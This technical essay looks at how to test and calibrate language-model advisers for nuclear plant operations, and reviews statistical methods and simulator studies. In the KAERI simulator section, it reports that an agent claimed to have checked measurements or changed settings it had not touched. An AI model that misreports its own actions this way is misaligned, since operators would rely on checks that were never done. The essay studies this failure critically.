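Testing can't support claims of very low failure rates, as Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued in the early 1990s for the most critical software. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets that target would require three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 340 years.

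The theory works better for modest claims about systems that act only on demand. In *NUREG/CR-7234*, the NRC published a statistical testing approach for the probability that a digital safety system fails when the plant needs it. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives a simple form of this calculation:

probability of failure on demand = Σ P(x) × F(x),

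where P(x) is how often situation x occurs in use and F(x) is 1 if the system fails in that situation and 0 if it doesn't. The set of all the P(x) is called the operational profile. Even a deterministic program has a failure probability in this sense, because nobody knows which situations it will meet next. For a language model, F(x) becomes a probability between 0 and 1.

The number of known faults is a poor measure of reliability because some faults rarely cause failures. Zhao describes a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults belonged to a class that caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Tests for finding faults therefore need different scenarios from tests for estimating a failure rate, and a plant needs both kinds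 of test.

### Where language models strain the assumptions

The calculation is valid only if the tests reflect real use, the results are independent, someone can tell right answers from wrong ones, and the system stays the same. Each of these conditions is harder to establish for an AI adviser.

An adviser's overall failure rate depends on the mix of situations it faces. If it misdiagnoses 20% of leaks and 0.5% of everything else, it fails about 0.7% of the time where leaks make up 1% of questions, and about 2.5% of the time at an older plant where they make up 10%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases often don't follow the distribution expected in use.

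A test set that mirrors everyday use may contain no accidents, because they are so rare. If 1 question in 10,000 concerns an accident, a random sample of 2,995 questions has a 74% chance of containing none. Engineers can include accidents in the tests more often than they occur and reweight the results to estimate the overall error rate. But that rate could be low even if the system often errs during accidents, so a plant would be wise to make a separate claim for each important type of fault. With 20 types and a target error rate of 1 in 100 for each, that takes 5,980 failure-free scenarios.

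Test results are not independent if the adviser remembers earlier conversations, or if one outdated document affects many answers. Engineers can clear the conversation between tests, but shared documents are part of the real system, so the tests have to include them. Pan and colleagues show how assuming independence can change a conclusion, using records of how often self-driving cars in California left autonomous mode. Waymo's rate appeared to be falling when the researchers treated the events as independent, but after they allowed for the extra variation in the monthly counts, they could no longer distinguish the trend from chance.

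The assumption that answers are judged correctly is probably the weakest. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 checked 100 plans for stacking blocks. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected 1 of the 55 valid ones. An engineer who relied on its verdicts would have counted 8 failures instead of 45.

A judge that catches only 7 of every 45 errors would raise the number of tests needed from 299 to about 1,925. If it also wrongly rejects 1 in 55 right answers, even a perfect adviser has less than a 0.5% chance of passing all 299 tests. GPT-4 is an old model and newer judges should do better, but a plant would still have to measure both error rates and have people review every reported failure.

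Answer keys written by people can be wrong too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a popular customer-service test because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

Finally, the system has to stay the same. Pan and colleagues say the evidence no longer applies when the model, its documents or its tools change. Applied strictly, this rule would make an adviser almost impossible to approve, since a plant may revise its procedures every week. Plants need a way to reuse some evidence after a change.

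### The Bayesian reply

Bayesian statistics combines test results with earlier evidence. Engineers start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and update it after each test. They can then state, for example, that "there is a 95% probability that this adviser fails less than once in 100 questions". The zero-failure rule doesn't support such a statement, because its 95% describes how the test would perform over many advisers.

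If engineers begin by treating all failure rates as equally likely, they need 298 failure-free tests, almost the same as before. If they also assume that an earlier version is similar enough for its 200 failure-free tests to count in full, they need only 98 new ones. But if the old results turn out to be irrelevant, 98 failure-free tests leave a 37% probability that the new adviser fails on more than 1 in 100 questions.

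Zhao points to conservative methods that require less prior knowledge. For example, an assessor might say only, "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000." The calculation assumes the worst prior that fits this statement, which is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 and a 10% chance that it is just above 1 in 100. After 83 failure-free tests, the probability that the rate is above 1 in 100 falls below 5%. If the assessor is only 50% sure, reaching that point takes 326 tests, more than the ordinary rule requires.

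An assessor therefore has to justify the 90% with evidence other than the tests. A physics-based diagnosis like PRO-AID's or records from a similar adviser at another plant might help, but a supplier's confidence would not.

Kaur's calculations show that a failure-free test record is weak evidence of reliability when failures are rare. Suppose engineers consider failure rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 equally likely. After 520 tests without a failure, the probability of the worse rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the choice is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result lowers it only to about 43%. Even a test record with one failure can be evidence for the lower rate, since one failure in 520 tests is much more likely at a rate of 1 in 200 than at 1 in 100.

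### Showing that a new version is no worse

After a small change, such as a revised template, engineers can compare the new version directly with the old one on the same scenarios. They need to show that it is not worse by more than a margin they chose beforehand. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. A simple version runs as follows:

1. Choose the scenarios, the largest acceptable rise in the failure rate and the confidence level.
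2. Run both versions on all *n* scenarios.
3. Count the scenarios that only the new version gets wrong (*b*) and those that only the old version gets wrong (*c*).
4. Calculate the rise in the failure rate, d = (b − c)/n, and its standard error, SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.
5. Accept the new version if d + 1.645 × SE, the 95% upper limit, is below the margin.

Suppose there are 500 scenarios and the margin is 2 percentage points. If only the new version fails on 10 scenarios and only the old one fails on 12, the failure rate has fallen by 0.4 points and the upper limit is a rise of 1.1 points. That is within the margin, so the new version passes. If the counts are 15 and 10 instead, the rate has risen by 1 point and the upper limit is a rise of 2.6 points, so the new version does not pass.

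An ordinary significance test would show no significant difference in the second case, because the 95% interval (−1 to 3 points) includes zero. Engineers who took "no significant difference" to mean "no worse" would approve the change. They would also be more likely to approve a bad version after a small test than after a large one, since small tests rarely find significant differences.

The number of scenarios needed depends on the margin and on how often one version succeeds where the other fails. If the two versions are equally reliable but have different outcomes on 5% of scenarios, engineers need about 773 scenarios to have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 2 percentage points. A margin of 1 point requires about 3,090. Miller gives a similar formula for detecting a difference rather than ruling one out, which under his assumptions requires 969 questions for a 3-point difference.

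Testing both versions on the same scenarios is much more efficient than using separate sets, because a hard scenario tends to be hard for both. Repeated runs also help if answers vary between runs. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, running each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Engineers should average the runs for each scenario before comparing versions, or they will count the same scenario more than once. If there are few scenarios or few disagreements between versions, the formula in step 4 is unreliable, and Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method for paired results is a better choice.

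Frequent updates could gradually make a plant's adviser less reliable. If each test allows the failure rate to rise by up to 2 percentage points, five updates that each raise it by 1.5 points could all pass, yet together they would raise it by 7.5 points. To prevent this, engineers can compare each new version with the first approved version as well as the previous one.

An average can also improve while the most dangerous errors increase. A new version might correct ten harmless mistakes about maintenance records and start missing one kind of coolant leak. Engineers would need to review critical scenarios separately and investigate every new failure. Even if they find no new failures in 50 critical scenarios, the rate of new failures in such scenarios could still be as high as about 6%.

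## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

Even with evidence that an AI adviser fails on fewer than 1 in 100 answers, a crew still has to decide whether to believe each one. A confidence figure beside each answer could help the crew decide which ones to check most carefully, but only if the figures match how often the answers are right. In published tests, the match tends to be worst on the hardest questions.

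### Three ways to measure calibration

Suppose an adviser gives 100 diagnoses and marks each one either "90% sure" or "60% sure".

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Error in the stated figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 10 points too high |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points too low |

A reliability diagram plots each row as a point, with stated confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. If calibration is perfect, all the points lie on the diagonal. The 90% group lies below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence, and the 60% group lies slightly above it.

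Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. Engineers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. In this example, ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08. Comparing only the overall averages (78% stated, 74% right) would give a gap of 4 points, because the two errors partly cancel.

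Errors can also cancel inside a bin, so ECE depends on where engineers draw the boundaries. For this reason, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, prefer the Brier score, which needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the result y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)².

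A right answer marked 90% adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The adviser's 100 diagnoses score 0.194, where lower is better. Marking every answer "74% sure" would have scored 0.192, so the adviser's confidence figures did slightly worse than a single fixed figure would have.

### How a perfect average can hide abnormal events

An AI adviser can be perfectly calibrated on average and still mislead a crew in an emergency. For example, if it marks 1,000 answers "90% sure" and 900 are correct, its stated confidence matches its overall accuracy, but most of the 100 wrong answers could have been given during emergencies.

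| Situation | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Abnormal | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is zero because the stated confidence is 90% and exactly 90% of the answers are right. During an abnormal event, though, all of the crew's questions fall in the second row, where the stated confidence is twice the actual accuracy.

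A second adviser gives the same answers but marks the routine ones 95% and the abnormal ones 45%. Its ECE is also zero, but its Brier score is 0.0675, compared with 0.09 for the first adviser, because the Brier score also rewards separating right answers from wrong ones. This ability is called discrimination, and researchers often measure it by the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first adviser's AUC is 0.5, no better than a coin toss, and the second's is 0.75.

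A plant would need a separate reliability diagram for each important kind of event. That takes many more test cases than an overall figure, since even with 100 cases, 45 right answers are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 55%.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model how sure it is. This works with any model, but the figure is generated text like the rest of the answer. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that on one test, chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their replies and reasoning models did so in 61.1%. A stated confidence of 85% may therefore be closer to a loose expression such as "fairly sure" than to a measurement.

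Models also tend to rate their own answers too highly. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models' stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as their own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. An engineer could therefore put the adviser's diagnosis into a new user message, as if an operator had written it, before asking for a rating. In the tests, this reduced overconfidence but didn't remove it.

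The second source, token probabilities, comes directly from the calculation that produces the text, but these probabilities measure how likely the next word is, not whether the diagnosis is true. If the model gives "real" a probability of 50% and "genuine" 30%, it gives a real temperature rise a total probability of 80%, but the top token's 50% makes its confidence look too low. Step-by-step reasoning can make confidence look too high. Once the model has written "therefore the cause is a sensor fault", it is almost certain to repeat those words in the final answer, however weak the reasoning was. Michael and colleagues moved their analysis of token probabilities to an appendix because of this problem. Many commercial services don't supply these probabilities at all.

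One way to avoid the wording problem is to ask the model whether its answer is true and read the probability of the token "true". In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests of chat models, this gave a lower ECE than a stated percentage for all six models. But Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than the probabilities of the answer tokens in GPT-4o and two Llama models. The methods differed, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked about options the model hadn't chosen. Neither result shows which source a plant should use, so engineers would have to compare the sources on their own adviser.

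The third source is agreement among repeated runs. If eight of ten runs diagnose a sensor fault, the software could display 80%. This method needs no access to the model's internals and can show when the diagnosis varies from run to run. It fails when the runs repeat the same error. The adviser discussed earlier, which was right about a slow leak only 18% of the time, would typically show about 80% agreement on the wrong diagnosis. A deterministic adviser with one fixed seed would always show 100%.

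### Measurements on recent models

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models released up to mid-2025 and registered their analysis plan beforehand. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Overconfidence grew with difficulty, a pattern psychologists had already found in people and call the hard-easy effect.

To isolate the effect of difficulty, the researchers asked the models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached, then to state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. They calculated the true chance from US life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' stated confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. When it only had to be within 20 years, their stated confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. Because the kind of question stayed the same, this is good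 evidence that confidence responds too weakly to difficulty. A decision-support system with the same weakness would be most overconfident about the faults that are hardest for it to diagnose.

Reasoning models did much better on this test, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for chat models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and also found that more reasoning generally helped. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at its low reasoning setting to 0.117 at its standard one, but was no better at the high setting (0.121).

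Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores in that test, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% every time would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, had the worst score, 0.367. A plant that chose a small model for faster responses could get much less useful confidence figures.

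Calibration varied similarly between models on proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on a task of filling gaps in proofs, and above 0.4 for several older models. At the highest confidence level, where a crew would be least likely to check, GPT-5.2's error was 0.008 and Gemini 3.1's was 0.12.

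Sánchez (2026) reports in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* that on easy questions about charts, GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and was right 97.1% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated an average confidence of 97.8% but was right only 84.3% of the time. On harder questions that required combining facts from several financial documents, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 82.9% of the time when its folder held only the relevant documents and 78.9% when the folder also held irrelevant ones. Sánchez writes that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, which would make their stated confidence useless for identifying wrong answers. However, the harder test had only 41 questions, and Sánchez warns that several of the paper's conclusions depend on the grading method.

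### Does training still make calibration worse?

Earlier research, including OpenAI's report on GPT-4, found that models were well calibrated after learning to predict text but less so after post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. A likely reason is that people prefer confident answers.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this still held for the six open-weight models they tested, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Putting the question in the usual chat format added another 2.7 points to ECE. The increase varied widely between models, with ECE rising from 0.06 to 0.11 in the larger Llama model and from 0.06 to 0.42 in the smallest Gemma model.

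Outsiders can't repeat this comparison on the leading commercial models because suppliers don't usually release the versions from before post-training. The Nuclear AI Wiki's entry *Calibration* is probably too broad in presenting the damage as a general consequence of this kind of training. Claude Opus 4.6 has been through post-training, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues found it *under*confident in all four of their question categories.

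Engineers can also correct confidence figures afterwards. If answers marked 90% have been right 80% of the time, the software can display 80% instead. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists several such methods, including temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a constant fitted to past answers. The correction depends on the quality of those past answers, and according to the wiki, no representative set of questions with known answers exists for nuclear applications. A correction fitted to the 1,000 answers above would change nothing, because their stated confidence already matches their accuracy on average.

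### Idaho National Laboratory's test

Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, looked for a check that ordinary nuclear staff could do themselves. They used AiVA, the Idaho laboratory's assistant based on GPT-4o, and put three questions to it in three wordings each. They then scored how similar the answers were by cosine similarity:

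similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a and b are lists of how often each word occurs in the two answers. Answers with the same words in the same proportions score 100%, and answers with no words in common score 0%.

| Question | What the answers contained | Similarity between answers |
|---|---|---|
| What trash racks do (they keep debris out of a plant's cooling water) | The same explanation three times | 85–88% |
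| The stiffness of Inconel 690, a nickel alloy | 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals | 63–95% |
| How stress affects the time operators take to act | Overlapping lists of reasons why stress slows them down | 77–79% |

The answers about Inconel and stress shared omissions that the scores couldn't reveal. The alloy's stiffness falls from 211 gigapascals at room temperature to 125.5 at 2,000°F (about 1,090°C), but none of the three answers mentioned temperature. Some kinds of acute stress make people act faster and commit more errors, which could be more dangerous in a control room than slowness, but all three answers on stress said only that it slows operators down.

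Cosine similarity also ignores word order, so two answers that list the same steps in a different order would score 100%.

Lybeck and colleagues asked AiVA how confident it was on only one subject, the trash racks, and it replied that it was "highly confident". Nine answers and one statement of confidence can't show whether the assistant is calibrated, and the researchers don't claim they do. They also asked all versions of a question in one conversation, so the earlier answers may have influenced the later ones.

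The researchers got a more promising result when they asked a follow-up question about what mattered most in determining the alloy's stiffness. AiVA's answer was temperature, the missing condition that it had not supplied unprompted. An adviser's template could require every diagnosis to list the conditions it depends on, which would give operators something specific to check.

### Declining to answer

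Abstention means withholding an answer when confidence is too low. The threshold should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong diagnosis does 20 times as much harm as leaving the crew to diagnose the fault themselves, the software should show a diagnosis only when the chance of error is below 1 in 20, which means a confidence threshold of 95%. If answers marked 95% are right only 80% of the time, they will be wrong four times as often as the designers intended.

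The two advisers with 1,000 answers show why discrimination matters here. The first marks every answer 90%, so any threshold shows all its answers or none. With the second, a threshold of 90% withholds all 100 abnormal answers. That removes 55 of its 100 errors, but it also removes 45 correct diagnoses and leaves the crew without advice during every abnormal event. This may be the right choice, provided the screen states plainly that there is no diagnosis, because the crew could take a blank panel as a sign that nothing is wrong.

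Sánchez's experiment offers some evidence against forcing an answer. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to search a full folder of documents and could answer when it was ready, it was right 88% of the time. When the software cut off the search and forced an answer, it was right 44% of the time. For Anthropic's Fable 5, the figures were 87% and 72%. Harder questions probably took longer to search, so the cut-off may not have caused the whole difference. An unfinished search is still a useful reason to withhold a diagnosis.

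Models can't be relied on to decline to answer on their own. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 set of unanswerable questions on which extra training in reasoning could make models less likely to decline. A model whose calibration improves with reasoning therefore won't necessarily get better at declining.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces a single diagnosis with a list of possible ones and guarantees how often the list will include the right one. For a 90% guarantee, engineers could proceed as follows:

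1. Collect 99 cases with known causes that played no part in building the adviser.
2. For each case, have the adviser assign a probability to every possible cause, and record a score of 1 minus the probability it gave to the true cause.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. In each new case, list every cause with a score of 0.7 or less, which means a probability of at least 30%.

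If the adviser gives "sensor fault" 60% and "real rise" 40%, the crew sees both. At 85% and 15%, it sees only "sensor fault".

The guarantee holds because, if the new case comes from the same mix of situations as the other 99, the score of its true cause is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. That score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, which puts the true cause on the list. With *n* cases and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The adviser's probabilities don't need to be calibrated, but poor ones make the lists longer and less useful.

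But the 90% is an average over all cases. If one case in ten is abnormal, the lists can reach 90% by containing the true cause in 95% of routine cases and 45% of abnormal ones. The guarantee does not apply once an accident begins, because new cases no longer come from the same mix as the 99 cases. It also does not apply after a change to the plant that alters its readings, or if the simulator that supplied the 99 cases differs from the real plant.

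Engineers can calculate a separate threshold for each kind of event if the software can recognise the kind before it knows the cause. A 90% guarantee needs at least nine cases of each kind, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99. With only nine, the threshold depends heavily on which nine the engineers collected. There is a 13% chance (0.8⁹) that lists based on it will include the true cause less than 80% of the time.

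The method also needs a fixed set of possible causes. An accident left out of that set can never appear on the list, no matter how high the promised percentage.

### What users infer from an explanation

Without a confidence figure, people judge an answer by its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how accurate these judgments are. The 301 participants, recruited online, read a question and a language model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. They did not see the model's own probabilities.

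The three models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the models' normal explanations did less well, with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, and generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations raised participants' confidence further but didn't help them identify wrong answers.

The researchers also had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's estimates rose with the confidence expressed. The researchers then kept only the responses in which the phrase matched the model's probability. In this subset, participants' estimates were better calibrated and had a higher AUC. This analysis simulated matched wording using existing responses, so it's weaker evidence than an experiment that gave people matched wording throughout.

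Better estimates didn't lead to better decisions. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time across the multiple-choice experiments. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right in 39% of those cases. Steyvers and colleagues attribute this to participants' lack of specialist knowledge. Control room operators have training and redundant instruments, so a warning that a diagnosis is doubtful should be more useful to them. The study also used much older models than today's.

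### A score, a track record or nothing

Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that operators who see no confidence figure would judge the AI's reliability by the length and tone of its explanations. A plant that shows no figure should at least keep explanations short and ban phrases such as "I am certain".

A raw confidence score looks too precise. The wiki's *Calibration* entry warns that operators may treat "AI confidence: 92%" like an instrument reading, and recommends pairing any score with the adviser's past accuracy on similar questions. The wiki cites no experiment for this advice, and Steyvers and colleagues tested neither numerical scores nor track records. Still, unlike "90% sure", "right in 45 of 100 similar cases" is based on results and shows how much evidence there is.

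Track records can also mislead, depending on how the plant groups the cases. Suppose an adviser has diagnosed a sensor fault 200 times and been right 190 times. The other ten cases were coolant leaks, and it has correctly identified only five other leaks. When it next mistakes a leak for a sensor fault, the screen will accurately show "right in 190 of 200 cases", but the crew also needs to know that the adviser has missed ten of 15 leaks. A good display would give both figures and list the readings that distinguish a leak from a faulty sensor.

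The record also becomes less relevant each time the adviser changes, and rare events may have no record. When there is no record, the display should read "no comparable cases" instead of showing the overall average. On present evidence, this kind of record is a better choice than a raw score, but only experiments with operators can show whether it improves what they do.

A plant also has to explain the adviser's general limits before anyone uses it. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) provides a one-page format for this, developed mainly at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. The format rates an AI system for a particular user and task on five dimensions, from level 1 (not addressed) to level 4 (comprehensive). A system receives a level only if it meets every requirement for that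 level.

Their example is ChatGPT with GPT-4, answering nuclear science questions for an analyst who checks compliance with nonproliferation agreements:

| Dimension | Level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | 2 | Tested on general science questions, but not on this task, and no uncertainty figures for users |
| Bias and robustness | 2 | Some studies, but none on nuclear questions |
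| Transparency | 1 | Users can't inspect the model's weights |
| Safety and security | 2 | Safeguards exist, but users can't verify them |
| Usability | 3 | Clear interface and good documentation |

The levels describe how well people know the system, not how good it is. An adviser that is wrong 40% of the time could reach level 4 for performance if engineers had measured its errors, their causes and their effect on users thoroughly enough. An operator who took "level 4" as a mark of accuracy would trust the adviser too much. Steinmetz and colleagues report that the model has been useful in their discussions, but they didn't test whether it helps users calibrate their trust. The model's most useful requirement for a control room is at level 3, where developers must measure performance on the actual task and estimate its uncertainty. The adviser that marked every answer "90% sure" could technically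 meet that requirement, so a plant would also need to require separate results for abnormal events.

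## Simulator tests of language models on reactor tasks

Engineers have to give an AI adviser plant data and check what it does to measure it on its actual task. In a simulator, they insert the fault themselves, so they know the right diagnosis. Researchers in South Korea and the United States have run several such tests since 2024. Most are demonstrations, which show that a system can do a task at least once. Estimating reliability would require many different scenarios and a clear rule for counting failures, and the published tests fall well short of that.

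### A hundred runs of one procedure

Much of this work comes from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), which uses an IAEA-distributed training simulator of a small, 45 MW (electrical) pressurised water reactor. KAERI's systems go further than advisory AI because they are agents that can read measurements and send commands to the simulator. The tests are still relevant because advisory AI also has to choose the right action, even if a person carries it out.

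*Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments. In the first, an agent with access to a prediction program and plant documents had to deal with an abnormal concentration of boron, which absorbs neutrons and so affects the reactor's power. In the second, the agent had to write a new procedure modelled on an existing manual.

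In slides for *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control*, Cha (2026) reports success rates of 96.67% for abnormal situations and 100% for writing procedures, but doesn't give the number of runs. If the first figure is a share of whole runs, the smallest possible test is 30 runs with 29 successes, which would support a failure rate below about 15%.

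Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the most repeats, in the study that Cha's slides accompany. They had GPT-4o shut down the simulated reactor and restart it to full power, a procedure with 26 steps and 66 actions. They compared a single agent with a team of three, in which a planner proposed actions, a leader approved or rejected them, and an executor carried them out. They ran each set-up 100 times at temperature 0.3 and used software to record the results.

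The single agent had a "task completion rate" of 66.12% and the team 78.46%. The paper defines this as the percentage of successful scenario completions, but 100 runs can only produce whole percentages. The figures may instead be the average share of steps completed, since both match a whole number of steps (1,719 and 2,040) out of the 2,600 in 100 runs. If so, far fewer runs may have reached full power. The researchers found that errors were concentrated in steps 14 to 26. If every failed run completed at least the first 13 steps, at most 32% of the single agent's runs and 57% of the team's could have finished.

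If the figures describe whole runs, the 95% interval for the team's advantage is about zero to 25 percentage points. Cha and colleagues acknowledge that they calculated no confidence intervals and tested only one scenario.

The failures are more informative than the averages. As the conversation grew longer, the single agent lost track of restrictions it had looked up earlier. The team's leader stopped some bad plans before they reached the simulator, even though it used the same model as the planner. But sometimes the leader kept rejecting plans until the planner ran out of attempts, and the run stalled. A completion rate counts a stall and a wrong instruction as the same kind of failure, although leaving the crew without help is usually safer than misdirecting them.

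The paper reports no measure of agreement between the 100 runs. They could all have failed at the same step or at many different ones, and a plant would respond differently in each case. Trainers can teach crews to expect a failure that always occurs at the same step.

### What counted as success

Han, Yu and Kim (2025), in *Development of an Autonomous Reactor Operation LLM Agent for Real-Time Detection*, tested an agent that is closer to an adviser because it needs an operator's approval before it responds to an alarm. They used GPT-4o at temperature zero and tested two scenarios on the same simulator: a control rod that was too low and reactor power that was too high. The agent succeeded in all ten runs of each scenario, though a perfect score can mean little if the test is easy to pass.

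To count as a success, a run had to meet five conditions:

- the system raised an alert;
- the agent showed the operator a report;
- the agent did nothing before the operator approved its plan;
- it carried out the planned actions afterwards; and
- the software closed the incident.

These are sensible checks of the approval process, but they don't test diagnosis. Ordinary software raised the alert when a measurement crossed a fixed limit, so the agent didn't have to identify the problem. Closing the incident is also weak evidence that the plant had recovered. Han and colleagues write that the software had no separate stage for rereading the measurements and deciding whether the actions had worked.

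*LLM-Based Integrated Control Agent System for Nuclear Reactor* (Lee, Kim and Yu, 2025) describes a KAERI test in which an agent followed a written procedure for lowering reactor power to 90% and raising it again. The agent sometimes reported actions it hadn't taken, such as checking a measurement or changing a setting, but it carried them out when the researchers explicitly told it to. The researchers couldn't establish whether it had performed every step perfectly, because they hadn't built all the functions it needed.

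This kind of error is especially dangerous in an adviser. In the turnover case, the outgoing crew might read "I have compared the redundant sensors and they agree" when the adviser had read only one. The crew would believe that the check that could settle the question was already done. Ordinary software should therefore list the readings the adviser actually retrieved, with their times, next to its answer.

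A test can also be too easy because every case has the same right answer. Athe, Dinh and Lin (2024), in *Using Generative AI to Implement the Discrepancy Checker*, wanted a language model to warn operators when a sodium-cooled reactor moved outside the conditions a recommendation system covered. One sodium temperature, for example, had to stay between 380°C and 389°C. They typed values into the model by hand instead of connecting it to a simulator.

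After extra training on the rules, GPT-3.5 correctly raised the alarm at 400°C, but in further tests it seemed to give the same message whatever the temperature. It would have had a perfect score if the researchers had tried only abnormal values. The same problem can affect tests of newer models, even though GPT-3.5 is old and a simple program can compare a temperature with two limits. A test for the coolant adviser needs to include real temperature rises as well as faulty sensors.

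In *Operator Assistance Framework for Heat Pipe Cooled Microreactor using Domain-Specific Language Model*, Jin and Bang (2026) adapted GPT-2, a much older and smaller model than GPT-4o, to assist operators of a heat-pipe microreactor. This is a very small reactor that removes heat through sealed pipes in which a fluid evaporates and condenses. They adapted the model with 253 sample dialogues generated from an experimental facility. Other programs classify the facility's condition, and the language model interprets the results for the operator.

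The paper shows one dialogue, from a normal start-up, in which the right advice was to take no corrective action. A model that always recommended doing nothing would have given the same advice. Jin and Bang set aside a tenth of the dialogues for validation but report no accuracy for them. Even if the model had handled all 25 or so of these dialogues correctly, that would be evidence only that its failure rate is below about 11%.

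*Pre-Execution Dual-Gate Verification and Dynamic Procedure Reconfiguration for LLM Agent System* (Kim, Baek and colleagues, 2026), one of KAERI's newer papers, adds two checks intended to catch bad plans before the agent acts on them. The first uses plant data to determine whether a step is possible, for example whether a valve still works. The second applies fixed safety rules and then has a language model assess the overall risk. If a step fails either check, the agent revises that part of the plan and submits it again.

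The system responded as designed in all three test cases: normal conditions, broken equipment and an unstable plant. This shows that each branch of the program can work, but operators would also need to know how often the checks let a dangerous step through. The language model's assessment is a particular concern because it may share errors with the model that wrote the plan.

### A language model connected to real equipment

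*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* describes a testbed at Texas A&M University with real pumps, pipes and sensors but no nuclear fuel. Four electric heaters warm the liquid in the first of three connected loops, and a motor moves a dummy control rod. Researchers use a digital twin, a simulation of the facility, alongside the equipment to forecast its behaviour. GPT-4o receives the current measurements and the forecast.

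The paper includes one exchange, in which an operator asked GPT-4o about raising the idle facility's power to meet a demand of 1.89 kW. GPT-4o compared the measurements with the forecast, recommended a gradual change and told the operator to keep the heaters below 200°C and the loops below 80°C, limits already given in its instructions. The researchers assessed the answer in their discussion, without a scoring scheme or repeated runs.

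In their discussion, the researchers also credit the model with advice that isn't in the printed answer, such as raising power in 5% steps with 30-second pauses. The advice may come from another run, but they don't explain the difference. They also say the model flagged impossible readings, such as negative flow rates, but don't give the number of attempts or misses.

The printed answer also fails to mention a small inconsistency in the input. The total power was given as 0.00 kW, but the voltage and current multiply to about 0.026 kW. This is probably a harmless measurement error, but an adviser meant to catch faulty sensors should still mention it, or at least have a stated threshold for ignoring it.

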